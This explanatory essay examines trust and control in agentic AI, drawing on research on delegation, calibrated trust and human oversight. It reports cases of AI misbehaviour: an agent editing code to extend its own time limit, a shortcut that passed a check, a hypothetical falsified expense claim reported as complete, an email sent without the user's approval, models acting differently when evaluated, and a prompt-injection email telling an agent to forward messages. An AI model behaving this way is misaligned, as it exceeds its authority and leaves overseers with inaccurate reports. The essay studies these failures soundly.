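# Trust and Control in Agentic AI: What They Mean and How Far They Can Be Achieved

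## What is an AI agent, and what does a person hand over to it?

An AI agent is an AI model that decides its own steps and uses software tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes a goal, such as filing the expenses from a business trip, and works through files, websites and company systems until it has met the goal or needs a person. Most current agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. So far they are mainly used to write software, as Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* notes, but during 2026 their makers have also pushed them into office work and personal errands.

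No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), treats agency as a matter of degree. Under its definition, a system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, work in more complex surroundings, cope better with the unexpected, and operate with less supervision. Needing less supervision makes agents attractive, but a person who supervises less has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

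### The loop and its four parts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent first plans to transcribe each receipt photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and submit it through the company's system. It then carries out these steps in order until it observes that the expense system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information on what the cap is or which other rules might apply, so it adjusts by pausing to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Once the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises the plan and continues.

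The agent fetched the expense policy even though nobody had scripted that step. A conventional program would have stopped at the flag or sent the same charge again. The agent added the step through a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting, which an agent may repeat dozens of times in one task.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which is the software and instructions around the model, turns that text into action. It gives the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with the next step, often a call to one of the tools. The harness carries out the call (or refuses it), adds the result to the record and runs the model again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the research on agents, traces this pattern to early methods such as ReAct, which had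 a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. According to the review, a working harness also tends to contain memory, limits on cost, approval steps, monitoring, and procedures for recovering from errors.

Anthropic counts four parts in an agent. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness sets the rules the model operates under. In the receipts example, it might require the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or forbid it to submit any expense without the user's confirmation. The tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense software. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. An agent on a company laptop can access different data, and do different damage, than the same agent on a personal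 phone.

A well-trained model can still cause harm through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many powers, though public debate mostly concerns the model. The harness and tools also affect what an agent can do. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a coding agent that gives a model commands and feedback designed for it. Its developers argued from their results that such design choices materially change how an agent behaves. A safety result for a model therefore does not automatically apply to every product built on that model.

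Zhu and Cai instead divide the tools between harness and environment, and their fourth element is the delegator, the user or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. They also distinguish the delegator from people who are affected by the agent's actions but haven't delegated anything. In the receipts example, that might be the colleague in accounts who has to correct a wrong claim.

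### Handing over discretion

People have long delegated work to machines. A navigation app finds the route, and an airbag inflates without waiting for instructions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, argues that an agent's user delegates action and also discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow. The traveller who hands over a folder of receipts also hands over small decisions about whether a dinner counts as a client meal, what to do about an illegible taxi receipt, and how to respond when the system rejects the hotel expense.

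A person can also delegate to different degrees. Zhu and Cai describe a range from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions under approval, to changing things directly. An agent could draft the expense claim and leave the filing to the traveller, file it once the traveller approves, or file it without approval. The agent may have the same discretion over categories and odd cases in all three arrangements, but they differ in how many of its judgments take effect before anybody has looked at them.

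Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the gap between what the user asks for and what the agent does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can depart from what the user meant at either step. Suppose the traveller's photo folder also holds a museum ticket from a free afternoon. The goal was to claim what the employer owes, so a plan to submit every receipt in the folder would already be wrong. Now suppose the plan was sound but the system rejected the hotel charge. The agent could enter part of the bill as "meals" so that the rest fits under the cap. The system would accept both entries and the agent would report that it had filed everything, but the traveller would have made a false claim in their own name. In Anthropic's version the agent stops and asks, as its makers want, but the loop alone does not guarantee that it will.

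The false hotel entry is a made-up example, but agents have done similar things. Passi and Singh describe a test that the company Sakana AI ran on its "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research. The testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system treated the limit as an obstacle to finishing its task and tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

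A less dramatic but perhaps more worrying case comes from their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers. Someone who checked only the final speeds would have missed it, and a traveller who checks only that the total of an expense claim looks right is in the same position.

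Neither case shows how often such things happen, because the laboratory was testing agents on prepared tasks and Passi and Singh chose their examples to show what failure looks like. But the problem can occur without a defective model or a careless user. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "organize my files" and finds that it has deleted apparent duplicates and rearranged the folders, which the request could be read to allow. The user could prevent this by spelling out every rule and exception in advance, but that would mean doing much of the work themselves.

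### The parties and the limits they set

Three parties shape what an agent may do. The builder makes the model or the product around it. The deployer is the organisation that decides where and how to use the agent in its work. The user gives the agent a particular task. In the receipts example, these are Anthropic, the traveller's employer and the traveller. One organisation can fill more than one role, and someone who uses an agent privately has no employer as deployer and depends on the builder's default settings. These terms follow Passi and Singh. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for the firm that builds and runs a product on top of a model, a firm that Passi and Singh would count among the builders.

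The parties matter because several of them could usually have prevented the same accident, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user, living outside Japan, who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the system more reliable. The firm running the product could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent.

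An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, data and systems that the user or organisation has allowed it to use for a given task. At the start of the receipts task, the scope covers the photos and the expense system. The shared drive is added only if the traveller agrees. An agent can do the job badly within its authorised scope, as with the museum ticket, or do it well by exceeding that scope, for instance by reading the policy without asking.

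Permission prompts and sandboxes are two common ways to hold an agent to its scope. A permission prompt asks the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, long asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. How well this works depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach, whatever the model decides. If the receipts agent ran in a sandbox connected only to the expense system, it could not send the receipts anywhere else. Once set up correctly, a sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it also blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw, such as looking up the policy on the shared drive.

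Limits are necessary partly because outsiders can try to steer an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, to turn it against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox that includes an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. An attacker could hide similar instructions in a hotel invoice. The model receives both the user's request and the invoice as text, and may fail to tell which to obey. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but concedes that even the combined defences are no guarantee.

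### Agents at work unattended in late 2026

These questions matter because many people now use agents, and users no longer watch every step. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex data by OpenAI and university researchers, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. It also found a nearly tenfold rise over the same period in the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

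Such figures describe the size of the task, not how long the agent ran alone. Zhu and Cai warn against confusing the two, because the hours a person would need are a measure of difficulty and only weak evidence of how long an agent can safely run unsupervised. The best public data on actual running times are older. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, only the longest stretches grew, with the top one in a thousand going from under 25 minutes to over 45. Somewhat reassuringly, in the study's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But Claude itself classified the actions, and the sample ended in early 2026.

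Users and product defaults have since moved away from step-by-step approval. By June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August the company made an automatic reviewer the default on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams. The reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action in the person's place. In late October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. It now describes leaving its newer models to run for hours on large tasks.

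People also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than a tenth of Codex users manage three or more simultaneously at some point each week. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. By mid-October, over two thirds of its researchers had at least four agents running at the same time, according to company figures reported in the Russian-language news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A person cannot watch all of that work as it happens, but it still needs checking, because agents often fail when working alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they succeed on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of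 those that would take four to eight. These numbers come from companies that sell agents, and OpenAI's researchers are not typical users, although they have the most practice at delegating.

Consumers are starting to use agents too. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Duet joined OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse in a new class of always-on personal agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says that over 10 million people have used Muse, according to a Fortune headline that ran alongside Shao's *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026). Duet runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "a partner you can trust". Anthropic says Duet should check with the user before sending messages, paying for things, signing documents or deleting anything.

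In 2025, OpenAI had told users of ChatGPT's agent mode "you're always in control", a line that Passi and Singh single out. Together, the two slogans express the promises that come with nearly every agent now on sale. One is that the agent will act as its user would want, even when the user has given no instructions and is not looking. The other is that the user will remain able to decide what the agent does, see it, correct it and stop it while that still makes a difference.

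## What does it mean to trust an AI agent?

Promising that an agent will act as its user would want, even when nobody is watching, means promising that it can be trusted. In everyday speech, "trust" covers at least three things, each of which can exist without the others. Trust in the narrower sense is an attitude, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the agent's actions because they expect it to act as it should. Reliance is behaviour, acting on the expectation that the agent will perform, whatever one's attitude towards it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the agent and its surroundings that would justify trust.

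Relying on an AI agent is different from trusting it. An employee whose company has scrapped paper forms has to use the expense agent even if she suspects it of muddling her receipts. Her colleague trusts the agent completely but enters a single taxi fare by hand because it's faster. Lee and See explain such cases in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. They argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Codex's five million weekly users are therefore evidence of how much people rely on it, but only indirect evidence of how much they trust it. Switching off permission prompts in Claude Code is also only indirect evidence of trust, since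 some users may simply be tired of the prompts.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The definition of trust that Lee and See found most widely used comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

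Trusting someone requires a willingness to be vulnerable to them, while predicting their behavior does not. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what he will do, so they won't bring him any. An agent that deletes every file it classifies as a duplicate is predictable in the same way.

Trust also differs from safe cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any foul play, because the employee then risks little. Similarly, someone who runs an untested agent in a sandbox with no private data and no outside connections needs hardly any trust in it. To that extent control can replace trust, and people need trust most where they lack control. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to become more important as firms moved to self-directed teams,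 whose managers could no longer watch the work directly. A researcher running four agents at once has much the same difficulty watching their work.

Mayer and colleagues narrowed a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means adhering to principles the truster finds acceptable, so consistency alone is not enough. All three are matters of degree and depend on the truster's perception. People also differ in how willing they are to trust others in general.

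The three can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee looking for a mentor. If the employee confides a mistake, an honest and well-informed manager with no attachment to them might use it to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A well-meaning manager who doesn't know how the firm works could damage the employee's career.

For an expense agent, ability covers reading receipts and applying the rules. Integrity would cover staying within its authorised scope, asking when it should, and reporting truthfully what it did. The imaginary agent that relabelled part of a hotel bill as meals had plenty of ability but failed on integrity. Benevolence is harder to apply to an agent. A shopping agent could find good products and follow all its user's rules, yet steer the user towards shops that pay its maker a commission. The user would have reason to complain, but presumably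 about the maker. Lee and See similarly argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They replace benevolence with "purpose" (why the designers built the system and whether people use it accordingly), ability with "performance" (what the system does), and integrity with "process" (how it does it).

### Trust that fits the task

Too much trust and too little both cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

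Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add two other measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if a large change in the system's capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment or in a particular situation.

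Suppose an expense agent copies the amount correctly from 98% of receipts but correctly judges whether a meal was business or private only 70% of the time. Its user has the general impression that it is right about 84% of the time, which is the average of the two rates but wrong for both tasks. She rechecks amounts that rarely need it (under-trust) and accepts categories without checking, though 30% of them are wrong (over-trust). If her trust were more specific, she would shift her attention from the amounts to the categories. If an update then raised the agent's accuracy on categories from 70% to 95% and she kept checking as before, her trust would have poor resolution.

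People can make such distinctions, at least in simple settings. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. But trust and distrust also reinforce themselves. People may watch a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a system don't use it, so they never see it do well. The problem is worst with automation that takes action, because operators can observe it only while they rely on it. When a system only gives advice, people can see how good the advice is even if they don't follow it.

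Agents are probably harder to judge than industrial controllers. The same agent may book a flight and then edit a contract, and its user may never see enough of either task to judge the agent well. The agent's own assurances help little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are factually wrong.

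### A commitment, and the right reason to believe in it

If trust has to fit the task, whether somebody trusts an agent has no good general answer. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep a particular contract, meaning any explicit or implied commitment about how it will behave in a given context. "Book the cheapest direct flight" could be one contract and "never pay without asking" another, and a traveller may reasonably trust an agent to keep only the first. On this account, a person trusts an AI system to keep a contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to its actions, which requires that they see some risk.

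A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The more original part of the account is that a person's trust is warranted only if this capability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because developers with large budgets tend to produce both. But this user would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is good and never lets the user down. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust in a contract therefore need not be appropriate trust, since a person's beliefs about an AI system may have nothing to do with its actual trustworthiness.

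The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. For instance, a developer could weaken an expense agent's handling of foreign receipts in a trial and see whether users start checking those receipts. If trust stays the same because the agent still writes friendly, tidy summaries, then users' trust was based on the summaries.

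Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. A user can follow the system's actual reasoning and find it sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user can also rely on a record of good behaviour, as with a doctor whose diagnoses have long been right. A record warrants trust only if the tests resemble the situations where the user will depend on the system. This condition is hard to meet with agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

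This account works less well for agents. Jacovi and colleagues mostly use examples of models that classify or predict, such as credit-scoring systems, for which it makes sense to equate trustworthiness with capability. But an agent may be able to ask before making a payment and still not ask. For agents, the capacity to keep a commitment must therefore include either a tendency to keep it or a harness that enforces it whatever the model does.

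### Trust or only reliance?

Some philosophers would object that none of this is trust. Jacovi and colleagues trace the distinction between trust and reliance on inanimate objects, such as a stool that one expects to hold one's weight, to the philosopher Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). A person can feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but a stool that collapses has not betrayed anyone, because it had no intentions towards them. If an agent has no intentions either, its user can only rely on it. The definition by Mayer and colleagues seems to support this objection, since it covers only parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition.

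The word "perceives" allows for the opposite view. Jacovi and colleagues accept that AI has no real intent, but they observe that people attribute intent to it anyway and conclude that reliance is the wrong concept for how people deal with AI. It follows that a user who regards an agent as something like an assistant trusts it, while another user of the same software who regards it purely as a tool relies on it. This is a plausible description of users, but it does not fully answer the objection. People can feel betrayed when nobody has betrayed them, so a user's feelings cannot settle whether an agent can wrong its user.

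Trusting an agent can also mean trusting the people behind it. This view makes the best sense of betrayal, because a company can make a promise, break it and deserve the blame. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, although they treat trust in the developer as ordinary trust between people and leave it outside their model. One problem with this view is that the builder and the deployer can each blame the other, so a user who feels let down may struggle to tell which of them is responsible. Another is that a company with good intentions can still build an unreliable agent.

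What a designer should offer users depends on the answer. If users can only rely on an agent, as they rely on a ladder, its maker should give them its limits and test results, and avoid human touches that lead them to expect loyalty. Calling the agent "a partner you can trust" would then be a mistake about what kind of thing it is. If users are really trusting the makers, the makers owe them promises specific enough to break and a way to find out who broke them. If users trust the agent itself, rightly or wrongly, makers have to plan for users feeling betrayed, and an agent that oversteps may lose more goodwill than one that makes an ordinary mistake of the same size. A careful maker could meet all these demands without deciding which account of trust is right.

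### An email sent without asking

A small experiment suggests that users do react differently to oversteps and errors. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The documents were synthetic and the email account was a test account. After each task the students rated the agent on seven five-point scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. Their average ratings on three of the scales were as follows:

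| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 wanted a preview. Stakes alone cannot explain the reaction, since the researchers had designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could verify the answer before using it.

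Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users regret that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even when they rate the result a success. One student thought it risky to let OpenClaw send the email unchecked, but added that it "did a good job with the information provided". In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their directory during the schedule task, although the task had an average success rating of 4.30.

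The results support the idea less clearly than its name suggests. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about quality may explain part of the loss of trust. The researchers inferred regret from the comments rather than measuring it on a scale, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The task was to have the email sent, so in a sense the agent did as instructed. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought a guardrail should have held the email until a person had reviewed it.

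That comment is perhaps the study's most useful result. The student's principle was roughly "show me anything that goes out in my name", but the student had not stated it when giving the instruction. Permission to send an email did not include permission to send it unseen. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, this is a complaint about integrity, so a better-written email would not have resolved it. OpenClaw was able to display a draft, but the version in the study did not do so before sending. An agent can therefore gain in ability without gaining in integrity, and people will tend to give a more able agent more tasks in which the difference matters.

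### What trust requires of a design

OpenClaw's interface did not make clear when an action would take effect in the outside world, so the students had to guess. A design meant to earn trust should start with a stated commitment. Jacovi and colleagues advise developers to make their contracts explicit, so that users do not assume a contract the developer never meant to keep. Anthropic's statement that Duet should check with the user before steps such as payments is such a commitment, but the slogan about a partner is not, because it would be hard to name an action that clearly broke it.

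Users then need evidence that the agent keeps the commitment. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes a procedure in which a person writes down the contract, collects evidence about the model's behaviour, and estimates how likely the model is to keep the contract. The person then uses this estimate, along with the risks and possible consequences, to decide how much human involvement the system needs. For Duet's promise about payments, the relevant figure would be the share of payments for which it asked first. Its average success at running errands would be little evidence of whether it keeps that promise, or of how consistently it performs, which researchers measure separately.

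Finally, users need signals that let them adjust their trust. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews before actions, and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. People can observe an acting system only by relying on it. A preview eases this problem by showing them what the agent is about to do while they can still refuse. Prompts help only to the extent that people read them, so Pochampally and colleagues would reserve previews for actions that are irreversible or visible to others, and use a running log to show which files the agent touches. Such signals should be able to lower trust as well as raise it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that warranted distrust is useful because it lets people get good work out of an imperfect system. For example, a user who knows not to trust an agent with payments can still use it to read receipts, which it may do very well.

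## What does it mean to control an agent, and which features promise it?

Control over an agent is people's ability to set, observe, correct and stop what it does, in time to matter. They can have only part of that ability; for example, they may be able to see every step an agent takes but cannot halt any of them. The promise that users stay in control raises a problem older than AI agents. When computers began to run power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, the people in charge went from working the controls to watching a machine do it.

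### From operator to supervisor

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of an expert workshop, describes a person who sets a computer's starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer senses the process and acts on it. The term comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved.

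The supervisor's work is a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. A traveller using an expense agent plans when she decides which costs to claim, and instructs the agent when she gives it the receipts. She monitors its progress, intervenes if it mishandles the hotel bill, and learns to mention the nightly cap next time. Small adjustments happen constantly during monitoring, interventions lead to new instructions less often, and learning changes the plan only over long periods. *Automation*, a short later essay by Sheridan, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This step is useful for agents because a traveller can see that the system has rejected a claim without knowing why.

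Sheridan and Hennessy thought the systems were too complex for a supervisor to see everything, so they wanted a system to provide only the information that a decision needs, in the most understandable form. It should also alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention, and suggest what to do or lay out the likely results of each option. Four decades later, this is still a good specification for an agent's interface. But they had in mind trained operators of a single plant, while most people who use agents are untrained and have several things to look after.

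### Does more automation mean less control?

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation that many designers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 the computer ignores the person. Because the list has only one dimension, every step towards automation looks like a loss of control.

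Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on two separate scales rather than trading one off against the other, and argues that designers should usually aim high on both. People who use lifts or cameras appreciate the automation but still think of themselves as operating the device. A surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control than a scalpel would. He also insists that computers are not teammates or partners, because he thinks designers who stop picturing them that way build better tools.

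He allows for exceptions. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before anyone could intervene, so their safety has to come from careful design, testing and monitoring across many users. Playing the piano is another exception, because people want to do it themselves. Both automation and human control can also go too far. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic MCAS system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple device could prevent, such as an ignition lock that tests a driver's breath. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a restatement of the framework, calls these two dangers over-automation and over-control.

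Shneiderman is right that automation and human control can vary independently. An expense agent that shows the traveller a draft claim before filing it gives them more control than one that files at once, and it does nearly as much of the work. But his best examples do narrow jobs with visible results, such as a lift reaching the right floor. He places complex, poorly understood tasks with changing contexts at the research frontier, and those are the tasks people give to agents. He therefore makes high automation with high control a plausible design goal for agents, but no one can yet show that it is the normal case.

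### Meaningful human control

People who debate autonomous weapons have worried for years that a person could be "in the loop" without controlling anything. An operator who only presses a button when a light comes on affects what happens but decides nothing. Campaigners and governments therefore asked for "meaningful" human control, but without explaining in detail what that was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a detailed account, based on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions. It sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which it calls tracking and tracing.

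Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. A system can have a good record without doing this. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background. Shown a husky in the snow, it would have answered "wolf". An expense agent might likewise leave a foreign museum ticket out of a traveller's claim only because it could not read the language. The traveller would be satisfied until the agent claimed for a private dinner in her home town. To track her reasons, the agent has to change its behaviour when those reasons change, across a good range of cases. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control engineering, which is mostly concerned with the causal link between a controller and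 a machine.

The reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, employers or lawmakers as well as the user's, so a system can be under meaningful human control while it overrides its operator. An agent that refuses a traveller's request to relabel part of a hotel bill as "meals" may be tracking her employer's reasons. Meaningful human control therefore differs from "you're always in control", where "you" means the customer. It also does not guarantee good conduct, since a system can track bad reasons.

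Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the same person must have both kinds of understanding. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them meets the condition. The same gap could arise with an expense agent if its builder knows how often it misreads receipts but leaves the claims to the employer, and the employer takes responsibility for the claims but assumes that misreadings are rare.

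Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it acts, so a person can exercise control in advance. For example, if self-driving cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners could give the cars separate lanes to keep the two apart. Sandboxes for agents work in much the same way.

The account is hard to turn into a checklist because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, context determines whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, and people may disagree about both. But it does imply that putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough for control.

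### What the person in charge needs

A more practical account starts from the purpose of oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take that purpose to be reducing risk and ask what a person would need to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can take some action that would avert the harm. This excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work.
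- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a suitable action. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out, which takes attention. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the watcher lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

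On their view, the first three are together enough to make somebody morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. Someone without causal power or knowledge is therefore badly placed to prevent harm, and is also a poor candidate for blame. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone's crash, than participants who had one. Passi and Singh fear that agents will turn many users into "moral crumple zones", a term they borrow for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

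Passi and Singh wrote their own list of four components with agents in mind. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls do. Observation means seeing and being able to interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final result. Control, in their narrower sense, means directing the agent by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

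The two lists overlap a good deal. Knowledge and observation together give epistemic access, while control and intervention are forms of causal power. The components do not include the overseer's attention and motives, which depend more on the job than on the product. Passi and Singh expect deployers to provide time, training and authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that more stimulating and satisfying oversight work could help with attention and motives.

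Intervention depends on the other three components. Yet in the products that Passi and Singh observed, builders put the most effort into intervention, some into control, and the least into knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

### Can control take the place of trust?

Management researchers have debated whether trust and control are substitutes among colleagues and business partners, so that a firm that trusts its supplier can inspect it less. In *Trust and Control Interrelations*, Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema conclude that research offers no consistent evidence of this, though they cite a study by Costa in which members of work teams who trusted each other more also monitored each other less. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, proposing spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents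 with a poor reputation and minimal intervention for those with a good one. The students whom Pochampally and colleagues studied also fit the pattern, since their wish to be asked first exceeded their trust only for the email, but one task in so small a study is suggestive at best.

On the opposing view, trust and control support each other. Clear rules and measurements create a track record on which people can base their trust, and people who trust a controller resist the controls less. Das and Teng, whose work the same review discusses, suggested that control's effect on trust depends on the type of control. Strict formal rules deprive people of autonomy and can undermine trust, while shared goals and norms tend to build it. A study of long-term supply agreements between pharmacies and drug warehouses in Turkey supported both claims.

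Close monitoring may make an employee resentful and less willing, but there is little reason to expect that of an expense agent. A track record, however, is useful for software too. If the traveller approves every claim for two months and keeps the log, she has evidence about which approvals she could safely drop. Supporters of this view can also point out that an agent trusted to do more needs better controls. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the term "delegated trust" for cases where an agent may change code or run tools itself, and argues that this requires stronger oversight than trust in an agent that only assists.

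Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, argue that control requires new forms of trust, including trust in the control itself or in whoever exercises it. Sheridan and Hennessy describe plant operators wondering whether they can trust the warning indicators, and whether an emergency system will work if they need it. Similarly, a user who turns on an automatic reviewer doesn't need to trust the agent as much, but has to trust the reviewer.

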